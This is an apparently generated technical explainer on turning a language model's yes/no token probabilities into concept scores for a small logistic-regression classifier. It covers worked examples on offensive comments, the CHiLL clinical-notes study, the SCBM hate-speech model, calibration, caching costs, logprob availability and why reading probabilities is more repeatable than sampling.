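# Distilling a large language model's judgements into concept scores for a small, interpretable classifier

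## What it means to distil a language model into concept scores

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort texts into categories on request, for example by judging whether a comment is offensive. But it gives no explanation of its answer that a person can reliably check, and every answer requires running a very large model. One way around this is to ask the LLM smaller questions. Someone draws up a fixed list of concepts, which are named properties that a person could check in the text ("insulting", "generalising", "questioning"), and asks the LLM how far each one applies. Each answer becomes a number, called the concept score. A small statistical model, called the downstream classifier, then predicts the final label from those few scores alone.

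Researchers call the method distillation because it puts the judgements of an LLM with billions of parameters into a form that a very small model can use. The LLM that supplies the judgements is the teacher, and any smaller model that learns from them is a student. The method combines two older ideas, knowledge distillation and the concept bottleneck model.

### Reading a judgement off a language model

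Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", with the rest spread over other tokens. To write text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

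Sampling means picking that token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different texts on different runs. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous sampling is. The model first computes a raw score z for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with this rule, in which T is the temperature:

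p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", with raw scores of 2 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88. It falls to 0.73 at T = 2 and rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describes temperature as controlling the entropy, or spread, of the distribution.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples of the task, unlike a few-shot prompt. A model can classify a text without generating a response. In an earlier 2026 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" by prompting a model for its sentiment and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Concept scoring similarly prompts the teacher with a question, such as whether "insulting" describes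 a comment, and uses its probability of answering "yes" as the score.

A soft score is a number between 0 and 1, while a hard answer is either 1 for yes or 0 for no. There is some reason to think the extra detail in a soft score is worth having. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) tested eleven models on five classification datasets and measured how well different confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, scores built from the labels' token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for repeated sampling and for asking the model to state its confidence. Their labels were ordinary categories such as topics or intents, so the result applies to concepts only by analogy.

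### The small classifier

Logistic regression is the standard choice for the downstream classifier when readability matters most. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the intercept, and passes the total z through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probability of the label, and the classifier usually predicts the label when that probability exceeds 0.5. Training finds the weights and intercept that make the known labels of the training examples as probable as possible.

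Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review using six inputs, including its counts of words from a list of positive words and a list of negative words. Each positive word has a weight of 2.5 and each negative word a weight of −5.0, so a reader can see that one negative word cancels two positive ones. The total for the review is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that it is positive.

Anyone can follow that arithmetic, but its inputs are weak because word counts miss sarcasm, quotation and most of what makes a remark hurtful. A classifier built on concept scores uses the same arithmetic but replaces the counts with judgements that require some comprehension of the text.

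### Knowledge distillation

The word "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The most accurate systems were often large networks, or collections of networks with averaged predictions, and these were too slow to serve many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore trained a small network to reproduce the large one's probabilities, which they called soft targets. They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the strategy.

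The student learns from the large network's probabilities rather than just its best guess because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that is still far more likely than being mistaken for a carrot. A student trained only on the label "BMW" would not learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. These informative probabilities are often so small that they barely affect training, so they raised the temperature in the formula above until the teacher's distribution was suitably soft, and used the same temperature for the student during training. Temperature does not control random choice here, because nothing is sampled.

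On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one constant to correct for the missing digit, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the large network had assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

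The student can learn to imitate the teacher on images or texts that have no human labels. When true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues found that training the student to match both the teacher's soft targets and the true labels, with much more weight on the soft targets, worked better than using soft targets alone.

A student copies its teacher's mistakes, so the teacher's accuracy matters a great deal. The MNIST teacher had trained on 60,000 labelled digits, and the researchers knew its error count. An LLM that answers "is this comment generalising?" from a zero-shot prompt has had no such training for the question, and usually nobody has measured how often it is right.

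Distillation methods also differ in their access to the teacher. *White-box* distillation uses the teacher's internal numbers, such as its token probabilities. In *black-box* distillation, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the student can learn only from the teacher's written output, typically because the teacher is a commercial model behind an interface. Soft scores, as defined here, need the token probabilities, which favours open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them.

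### The concept bottleneck

Distillation alone produces a smaller black box. The interpretability comes from an older design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model first predicts named concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. They tested it on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing to predict a grade for arthritis severity, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

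The constraint did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. The typical error, on a grade running from 0 to 3, was 0.418 for the better bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck models did worse, with between 20% and 24% of predictions wrong, depending on how the researchers trained the model, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. In exchange, the constraint lets people correct the concepts a model uses. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that one value, and the grade changes with it. In a simulation of this, correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

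The design consists of two maps. Call f the map from an input to its concept scores and g the map from scores to a label, so that the whole prediction for an input x is g(f(x)). Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, use these letters for their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, which recognises hate speech by way of adjectives. (Koh and colleagues use the same two letters the other way round.)

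Koh and colleagues needed people to label every training example with both its concepts and its final answer, which they name as the design's drawback. For knee x-rays, the concept labels already existed because radiologists record them when they grade arthritis. But hardly anyone has marked thousands of online comments as generalising or not, so the LLM labels the concepts instead. People still provide the final labels.

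Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g. In independent training, g learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values f predicts, including the mistakes. Joint training adjusts f and g together, so the final labels can influence the concepts. When the LLM's parameters are left unchanged, the method is sequential, with f fixed from the start. If the LLM habitually gives low scores for "insulting", g can learn a larger weight to compensate. This becomes a disadvantage when people correct the scores. On the x-rays, after the researchers replaced all ten predicted concepts with true values, the independently trained model did best because only its g had learned from true values.

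### One comment, worked through

The following example is invented, numbers and all. A comment reads: "Everyone who moved here from that town is an idiot." The teacher gives it soft scores of 0.82 for "insulting", 0.74 for "generalising" and 0.15 for "questioning". From a few thousand comments that people had labelled offensive or not, a logistic regression has learned weights of 2, 1 and −1 for these concepts and an intercept of −1.5. The total is

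2 × 0.82 + 1 × 0.74 − 1 × 0.15 − 1.5 = 0.73

and the sigmoid of 0.73 is about 0.67. The classifier puts the probability of "offensive" at two in three and, with a threshold of 0.5, flags the comment.

A moderator can work out by hand how much each concept contributed to the total. "Insulting" added 1.64, more than twice as much as "generalising", and "questioning" subtracted 0.15. The weights are the same for every comment, so raising "insulting" from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to the total, which multiplies the odds of "offensive" by about 7.4. If the moderator knows that the writer was quoting somebody else in order to object, and lowers the score for "insulting" to 0.10, the total drops to −0.71 and the probability to 0.33, so the comment is no longer flagged.

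Rounding the same three judgements to hard answers of 1, 1 and 0 would give a total of 1.5 and raise the probability of "offensive" to 0.82. The classifier appears more confident because rounding discards the uncertainty in the teacher's scores.

### Three arrangements under one name

People use "distillation" to describe at least three setups, which differ in what has to run once the system is deployed.

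| Arrangement | What the small model learns | What runs on each new comment | Where human labels come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's final labels | Comment to label | The student | Optional in training |
| Classifying from the teacher's live scores | Concept scores to label (g) | The teacher and the downstream classifier | Final labels, to fit g |
| Imitating the teacher's concept scores as well | Comment to concept scores (f), and scores to label (g) | A small concept scorer and the downstream classifier | Final labels, to fit g |

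Imitating final labels is distillation in the sense of Hinton and colleagues. The teacher model labels comments as offensive or not, and a student model learns to do the same. The teacher is then no longer needed. This method costs little and needs no human labels, but it uses no concepts, so nobody can see why the student flagged a given comment.

If concepts are scored live, the system needs the teacher LLM for every new text, even after the classifier is trained. The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model works this way, despite its title. An unchanged LLM scores each text, and the human labels in the dataset train only g. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), an LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about each input, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the answers. Butler et al. count one LLM call per new input,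 the same number needed to ask the LLM for the label directly, so such a system makes classification easier to interpret but doesn't save money or time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts a typical LLM decision at half a second to five seconds, against 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised model, and at 40 to 400 times the cost, though the exact gap depends heavily on model size and hardware.

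Only the arrangement in which a student also learns to produce the concept scores offers both the savings and the legibility. It most closely resembles the "label-free" bottleneck models for images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one that learns its concepts from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase, and notes that the resulting concept labels are only as reliable as CLIP. The same limit applies to an LLM teacher, and the student may add further errors by copying the teacher imperfectly.

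Neither of the arrangements with concepts needs people to label the concepts. Fitting g in either one does require final labels from people, unless the developers use the teacher's labels instead, in which case the classifier learns to predict the teacher's labels. All three arrangements need some human labels for testing, to measure how often the system is right.

Whether it is worth distilling an LLM into concept scores therefore depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The first is whether the scores are repeatable, so that the comment about the town gets 0.82 for "insulting" tomorrow as well as today. The second is whether the classifier is readable, since a real list of concepts may run far beyond three and several may mean nearly the same thing. The third is whether the classifier is accurate compared with asking the LLM directly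 or training an ordinary model on the text. The fourth is whether the scores are true. An LLM can return 0.82 every time for a comment that insults nobody, and Butler and colleagues point out that in a system of this design, such an error passes directly into the scores the classifier learns from.

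## How a prompt becomes a concept score

A language model has no score for "insulting" stored inside it. It produces only probabilities for the next token, so the developer has to decide what to ask and how to turn the response into a number. Take the comment from the worked example, "Everyone who moved here from that town is an idiot", and the concept "insulting". The prompt puts both into a fixed sentence and asks the teacher whether the word describes the comment. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the first token of its reply look like this (these figures are invented too):

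| First token of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.70 |
| "yes" | 0.07 |
| "YES" | 0.01 |
| "No" | 0.17 |
| "It" | 0.03 |
| All others together | 0.02 |

### Four ways to get a number

The simplest method is to let the teacher reply once and record a hard answer. Under greedy decoding, the comment gets a 1, but so does any comment for which "Yes" is only slightly more likely than "No". Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues describe this as the established approach, but object that it is coarse and that the answer can change between runs if the program samples it.

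A developer can also ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" replies as the score. About eight of ten replies to this prompt would begin with some form of "yes". This method works with any interface that returns text, but ten replies cost ten times as much as one. With ten replies, the score can also move only in steps of 0.1, and chance alone can shift it by a step or two.

Another option is to ask the teacher to write out a rating, such as a number between 0 and 1, but it generates that number token by token. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1* points out that a model rating something from 0.0 to 2.0 must choose 0, 1 or 2 before choosing a decimal. The contributor recommends having the model pick from a fixed set of words and reading the probabilities of those words. This is one user's advice, but it fits Cook and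 Song's result that label probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

The last way is to read the probabilities in the table directly. The three forms of "yes" add up to 0.78, which is the score. The teacher runs once and doesn't need to generate a reply.

### From every positive reply to a short list of tokens

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues derive this last kind of score for their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model (SCBM). Their basic template is "Tell me if the adjective [adjective] describes the content of the following text: [text]?" Before it, they tell the model that it is an expert in social psychology and prefers short, concrete answers. The wording varies between datasets. In the German version, the question is whether the adjective describes the sentence "in any way", which is a looser criterion than in the English template.

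They define the score for adjective a and text t as the probability that the teacher gives a positive reply:

score(a, t) = Σ P(reply | prompt), summed over all positive replies

Positive replies include "Yes", "Yes, it does", "It certainly does" and endlessly many others, so nobody can compute this sum. The researchers therefore split it into the replies that start with "yes" and a leftover, ε:

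score(a, t) = Σ P(reply | prompt), summed over replies starting with "yes", + ε

The remaining sum still covers endlessly many replies, but nobody has to list them. The probabilities of all the replies that begin with the token "Yes" add up to the probability of "Yes" as the first token, which the model computes anyway. After dropping ε, they arrive at

score(a, t) ≈ Σ P(first token = y | prompt), summed over the listed "yes" tokens y

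A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of the word "yes", with different capitalization, leading spaces or punctuation. The researchers list six for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and thirteen for the later Llama 3.1, including the German "Ja". They repeat the calculation for each of more than 200 adjectives and pass the resulting vector to the classifier.

As a first check, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues scored 100 offensive German comments. Adjectives that describe hateful speech had much higher average scores than those that describe constructive replies, and the top ten included "derogatory", "degrading" and "slanderous". This suggests the scores are reasonable as a group, but it can't show whether "degrading" was right for any particular comment.

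### When the leftover matters

The researchers justify dropping ε by assuming that the full probability of a positive reply is proportional to the part they keep. They do not measure whether this is true.

If it is true, dropping ε does no harm. Suppose that, for "insulting", the leftover always equals a quarter of the "yes" probability. Every score for that concept is then too low by the same factor, and a logistic regression compensates by learning a weight 1.25 times as large. The factor can differ between concepts because each concept has its own weight. A constant leftover is also harmless, since the intercept absorbs it.

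The leftover probability is a problem when it varies between texts for the same concept. Suppose the teacher gives a positive reply to each of two comments with probability 0.8. For the first comment, every positive reply begins with "Yes". For the second, the reply begins with "Yes" with probability 0.5 and with "It does" with probability 0.3. The classifier receives scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and a single weight cannot correct this difference. Adding "It" to the list of "yes" tokens would not help, because "It does not" also begins with "It".

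Refusals cause a different problem. Chat models often decline to engage with abusive material, and a reply that begins "I can't" is neither a yes nor a no. SCBM's formula correctly doesn't count refusals as positive replies, but they can still lower a comment's score. If an especially vile comment gets "Yes" with probability 0.24, "No" with 0.06 and a refusal with 0.70, its score for "insulting" is 0.24, well below that of the milder comment about the town. If refusals are most common for the worst comments, the scores will be too low for the comments that should score highest.

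Some of SCBM's other results bear on this indirectly. SCBM scored the same texts under nine versions of the persona, including one with no persona. The average correlation between versions was about 0.9 on both datasets tested, and the lowest was 0.71, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. Two of the versions differed only in whether they asked for short answers, and their scores agreed very closely. If the scoring had missed many positive replies because they were phrased at greater length, asking for short answers should have changed the scores unevenly. Correlation ignores a uniform stretch or shift in the scores, but such changes are harmless. Differences in phrasing therefore probably did little damage here, although the test can't rule out refusals, which could lower the scores under every persona.

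The researchers also tried adding definitions of the adjectives, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to the prompt. This evidently changed the teacher's scores more than giving it a persona did. The correlation with the original scores was only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on the other. The definitions did not improve the final classifications.

### Comparing "yes" with "no"

The usual remedy for a varying leftover is to ignore everything except the two expected answers:

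score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

For the comment about the town, this gives 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.17) = 0.82, the figure in the worked example. The vile comment with the many refusals gets 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 instead of 0.24.

It is easy to see why other replies drop out. With one token for each answer and a temperature of 1, each probability is exp(z) divided by the same sum over the whole vocabulary. That sum cancels in the ratio, leaving

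score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no)))

This is the sigmoid of the difference between the raw scores of "yes" and "no". Raising the raw score of "I" or "It" lowers the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by the same proportion, so the result doesn't change.

The ratio doesn't show how rarely the teacher answers "yes" or "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "no" 0.001, the score is still 0.67. A developer who saves P(yes) + P(no) alongside each score can spot these cases and rewrite the prompt or send the text to a person. Using the ratio also assumes that the teacher's other responses would have split between "yes" and "no" in the same proportion. That may be wrong if the teacher refuses to answer because the comment is insulting.

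### Diagnoses from clinical notes

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) used this ratio in an early version of the whole method, applied to hospital records. Clinicians tend to prefer small models whose weights they can inspect, but much of the information such models need is in free text. The researchers used Flan-T5-XXL, an open-weight language model, to extract it. The model fits on a single graphics processor, so a hospital could run it without sending patients' records to an outside company.

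The first experiments used notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, and to identify which groups of conditions a patient had. The researchers used the ten most common diagnosis codes as concepts. For each code, they asked a question that began "Does this mean the patient has" and ended with the condition. In some runs they added two questions of their own, about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening.

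Many notes were too long for one prompt, so the researchers split them into pieces of up to 512 tokens, used at most four pieces per note, and kept the highest score for each concept. Keeping the highest score makes sense for a diagnosis that a note mentions only once. But it also gives long notes more chances to score high by accident, so a note's length can affect its score on every concept.

The records already contained diagnosis codes, so the researchers could check the teacher's answers against them. The scores matched the codes well above chance, though less well than the predictions of systems trained specifically to predict codes. Hospital coding is full of errors, so some of the mismatches may be due to incorrect codes.

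A fourth task, identifying twelve kinds of finding in chest x-ray reports, gave a cleaner comparison. A radiologist on the team wrote questions for 105 concepts, such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?" The radiologist then marked by hand which concepts applied in each of 50 reports. The teacher's soft scores matched these marks much better than they had matched the diagnosis codes. This suggests that faulty codes explain part of the earlier mismatch, but the texts and questions also differed, and the researchers had to leave out concepts that never occurred in the 50 reports.

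To test what soft scores add, McInerney and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to hard answers and another to the ratios. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. A coin toss gets 0.5. These are the results with the ten diagnosis questions alone, next to a model that used the recorded codes themselves:

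| Task | Hard answers | Soft scores | Recorded codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of conditions | 0.651 | 0.705 | 0.798 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.645 |
| Death in hospital | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.697 |

Adding the two extra questions raised the soft-score results to 0.719, 0.626 and 0.806. On the x-ray reports, soft scores reached 0.889 and hard answers 0.828. Soft scores did better in all seven comparisons, by between 0.02 and 0.09. The margins of error overlap in several of them, most clearly for readmission, but the consistent direction makes a real advantage likely. Soft scores require no extra computation, since the teacher computes the probabilities in either case.

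Surprisingly, the teacher's guesses at ten diagnoses predicted death better than the recorded diagnoses did. Perhaps the teacher detected conditions that were missing from the codes. Or perhaps its score for a diagnosis such as kidney failure also reflects how sick the patient is overall.

Readable concepts helped the radiologist find mistakes. In one case, the classifier predicted fluid in the lungs, contrary to the official label. The radiologist looked at the concepts behind the prediction, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong. In another case, the classifier gave a negative weight to a sign of air around the lung when predicting a partly collapsed lung, although such air can cause the collapse. The researchers suspect that radiologists who find air around the lung, the more dangerous condition, often don't also report the collapse, and that the weight reflected this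 habit.

McInerney and colleagues also warn against questions that restate the task. The answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help predict death but would not explain the prediction. They prefer questions that a reader can check against the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

### What the classifier can correct

A score of 0.8 is well calibrated if, among the cases that get 0.8, the concept applies in 80%. To check this, people must label the concept in a sample of texts. The advantage of soft scores in *CHiLL* was measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. It does not show that the scores were well calibrated, because scores can be in the right order and still all be too high.

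The downstream classifier's weights can make up for some errors of calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated score would be s, but the teacher gives 0.1 + 0.5s. If the right weight for s is 2, the classifier can use a weight of 4 and lower its intercept by 0.4:

4 × (0.1 + 0.5s) − 0.4 = 2s

The predictions are exactly the same. In general, logistic regression can undo any stretch or shift that applies equally to all texts, given enough training examples. (Many implementations penalise large weights, so the correction may be slightly incomplete.)

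Overconfidence is harder to fix, because it widens some gaps between scores and narrows others. A teacher might give 0.88 where 0.73 would be right, and 0.98 where 0.88 would be right, while leaving 0.5 alone. The correct scores then rise by 0.23 and 0.15, but the teacher's rise by 0.38 and 0.10, so no single weight can correct both steps. The developer can fix this by giving the classifier the log-odds of each score, log(s / (1 − s)), instead of the score itself. On that scale, the correct values are about 0, 1 and 2 and the teacher's are about 0, 2 and 4, so halving the weight corrects all of them. Lowering the temperature distorts probabilities in the same way. The developer must also replace scores of exactly 0 or 1 with something slightly less extreme, because their log-odds are infinite.

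Adjustments of this kind don't help when the teacher makes different errors on different texts. If the teacher misses ironic insults, it may give an ironic insult and a harmless remark the same score of 0.3 for "insulting". The classifier can then separate them only if their scores differ on another concept.

Even a correctable error can mislead people. A moderator who sees 0.5 for "insulting" will think the teacher was undecided, although in the example above 0.5 corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.8. If the moderator then raises the score to 1, the total rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2, although raising the calibrated score from 0.8 to 1 should add only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

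### The cost of one question per concept

SCBM runs its teacher once for every pair of text and concept. The German dataset has 8,541 comments, so scoring them all on more than 200 adjectives takes over 1.7 million runs. Each run is short because it stops before the first word of the reply, but most of the work is repeated, since the teacher processes each comment more than 200 times.

Caching avoids some repeated computation when prompts begin with the same words. As a transformer, the standard kind of language model, processes a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses again for later tokens. These depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so a program can save the keys and values for the shared beginning and reuse them.

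Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues cached only the persona. Suppose the persona takes 20 tokens, a comment 100 and the question 15, and there are 200 concepts. Without caching, the teacher processes 27,000 tokens per comment. Caching the persona reduces this to 23,020. Caching the comment as well would reduce it to 3,120, nearly nine times fewer than without caching, but only if the comment comes before the adjective in the prompt. SCBM's prompts for three of its five datasets already have that order. The other two put the adjective first, so the teacher has to recompute everything after it for each concept.

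A developer can also put all the questions into one prompt and have the teacher answer them in turn, as in the ten-question system from Butler and colleagues. This needs only one call, but the teacher's earlier answers then become part of the input for its later ones. A "yes" to "insulting" may make a "yes" to "hostile" more likely than if the questions were asked separately.

### Who can see the probabilities

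The provider of a commercial teacher decides which token probabilities to reveal. Providers that share them usually give them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. For example, a logprob of −0.25 means a probability of 0.78.

Access to logprobs has become less dependable at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Some older models do return logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got them from models GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned an error when a user asked for more than one alternative token. This limits concept scoring, because if the interface gives only the probability of the word the model chose, and that word was "No" at 0.17, the developer knows only that "yes" had a probability of at most 0.83. Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2*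 that the logprobs came back empty when the request also required a fixed reply format. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 in April 2027.

The users quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs. Even if they were available, logprobs would be less useful for these models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps often determine whether the model answers "yes" or "no", so the probability of that answer may be close to 0 or 1 and may change if the model reasons differently on the next run.

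In October 2026, however, OpenAI released a product that offers something close to concept scores directly. Its Decisions API lets a program send a text or image to the model GPT-6 Luna, along with a set of questions that have limited answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), one type of question, called a predicate, returns an estimated probability that a condition is true. Another type rates the input against ordered levels that the developer defines. A request can include up to 400 questions, enough for all of SCBM's adjectives.

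In *Release*, Willison (2026) puts the price at 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. With the token counts assumed above and no persona, one comment and 200 questions come to 3,100 tokens. If OpenAI counts the comment only once per request, scoring all 8,541 German comments would cost about $2.65.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues chose open-weight teachers because commercial models typically returned only hard answers. Predicates weaken that argument because they return a probability. But that number is the provider's own estimate, and it doesn't show how the model divided its probability among possible replies. When Willison asked whether a photograph named "two-pelicans" contained any mammals, for example, the predicate returned only a probability of 0.0. A developer can check such numbers for calibration against human labels, but can't compute P(yes) + P(no) from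 them. With an open-weight teacher, the developer can compute that sum for every text, and a low value reveals a refusal that would otherwise look like a "no".

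## Why reading probabilities is more repeatable than sampling answers

If a program samples the teacher's answers, it may flag the comment about the town today but not tomorrow, even though the comment, the questions and the model haven't changed. Reading the probability of "yes" removes this randomness without extra computation. Small differences in the teacher's arithmetic can still change the scores slightly between runs, and the scores can also change if someone rewords the question or replaces the model.

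### From a random answer to a random verdict

If the teacher answers "yes" with probability p, two sampled answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because "yes" then "no" and "no" then "yes" each occur with probability p(1 − p). The probability of disagreement is highest, at one half, when p is 0.5.

In the worked example, the comment scored 0.82 for "insulting", 0.74 for "generalising" and 0.15 for "questioning". Two sampled answers to the same question disagree 30% of the time for "insulting", 38% for "generalising" and 26% for "questioning". Two runs agree on all three concepts only about a third of the time.

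The classifier in that example had weights of 2, 1 and −1 and an intercept of −1.5. With sampled answers of 1 or 0, the total is positive only if the teacher says "yes" to "insulting" and doesn't combine a "no" to "generalising" with a "yes" to "questioning". The probability of this is

0.82 × (1 − 0.26 × 0.15) = 0.79

so about 21% of runs don't flag the comment. Two moderators who each run the system once get different verdicts a third of the time. With the probabilities themselves, the total is 0.73 in every run.

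Asking repeatedly and averaging reduces the noise. A single answer of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of k independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Multiplying a score by its weight w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent scores add up. This gives

variance of the total = Σ w² p(1 − p) / k

For the comment about the town, the sum is 4 × 0.148 + 0.192 + 0.128 = 0.91. The table shows the practical effect.

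| How the program gets the scores | Teacher runs | Standard deviation of the total | Runs that don't flag the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per concept | 3 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Ten samples per concept | 30 | 0.30 | about 2% |
| A hundred samples per concept | 300 | 0.10 | almost none |
| Reading p | 3 | 0 | none |

The formula assumes the answers are independent. If the teacher answers all the questions in a single reply, its earlier answers influence the later ones, and the noise in the total can be larger than the formula predicts.

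Replacing a random estimate with its expected value is an old idea in statistics, usually called the Rao–Blackwell argument after C. R. Rao and David Blackwell. The text and the question already determine p, so the random draw adds nothing but chance. Suppose the ideal score is t, for example the share of careful readers who would call the comment insulting. The expected squared error of one sampled answer is

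(p − t)² + p(1 − p)

and reading p leaves only (p − t)². If the teacher misjudges the comment, that remaining error is as large as before. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to tell whether a language model's reasoning is correct, describes a sampled verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it.

Other ways to get the same answer every time take less compute. One is to fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes this option for SGLang, a program that runs open-weight models. But the answer still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. With about 21% of seeds, the comment about the town would get through every time.

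Greedy decoding avoids random sampling, but it discards the teacher's degree of certainty. That information matters in the related practice of using a language model to grade texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely grade with the probability-weighted average of all grades. The average agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that soft scoring usually beat taking the most likely grade.

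### What noisy scores do to the weights

A developer may also fit the classifier to sampled answers. Their noise makes the fitted weights too small, in a way that is easiest to see in a linear regression with one concept. The slope of such a regression is the covariance of the score and the label, divided by the variance of the score. Sampling noise has nothing to do with the label, so it leaves the covariance unchanged on average, but it increases the variance. The slope is therefore the noise-free slope multiplied by

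Var(p) / (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / k)

where Var(p) measures how much the probabilities differ between texts and E[p(1 − p)] is the average noise of a single answer.

If the probabilities for "insulting" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and the average noise is 1/6. The slope then shrinks to a third of its noise-free value with one sample per text, and to five sixths with ten. The formula isn't exact for logistic regression, but noise generally shrinks its weights too.

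Sampling shrinks the weights of some concepts more than others. If the teacher's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1 for "insulting" but often near 0.5 for "generalising", sampling adds much more noise to "generalising" and shrinks its weight more. Some of the lost weight may shift to a related concept, such as "prejudiced". The weights then partly reflect how uncertain the teacher's judgements were, which makes them a less reliable guide to what makes comments offensive.

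Smaller weights are appropriate as long as the live system also samples, because the classifier should rely less on noisy scores. But a developer who trains on sampled answers and later switches to reading probabilities should refit the classifier, since the old weights will be too small for the cleaner scores.

Although the weights are too small, they are fairly stable, because random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of training texts. GermEval, the German dataset that Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues used, has 5,009 training comments. With one sampled answer per comment, the average score for a concept varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 0.007. Two developers who sample separately will therefore get similar classifiers. They can still get different verdicts on the same comment, because each prediction uses only one set of sampled answers, so the random errors don't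 average out.

### What the GermEval results measure

On GermEval, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 directly, three times per comment, whether the comment was offensive, and took the majority answer. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.700 ± 0.112 over five runs. SCBM, with the same model as its teacher, reached 0.781 ± 0.003. The two spreads measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much repeatability improves when a program reads probabilities.

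SCBM's classifier is a small neural network that starts training from random weights, and its five runs were meant to capture the effect of that random start. Logistic regression has no random start, and it reached 0.777 ± 0.000 on the same scores. Neither spread measures whether the teacher would produce the same scores again.

For the directly prompted model, the runs differed in the teacher's sampled replies, but ordinary sampling noise can't explain a standard deviation of 0.112. The test set has 3,532 comments, so even if every answer were a coin toss, accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 0.008, and macro-F1 would be similar. Something must have affected many comments at once. The paper doesn't give the cause, but a single failed run would be enough. For example, four runs at 0.756 and one at 0.476 average 0.700, with a standard deviation of 0.112.

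The difference is much smaller on the other datasets, so GermEval is a poor guide to its usual size. On three of the others, the spread was 0.013 to 0.018 for the prompted model and 0.006 to 0.011 for SCBM. On the last of these, the researchers trained and tested on five different splits of the data, so the spread also reflects differences between the splits.

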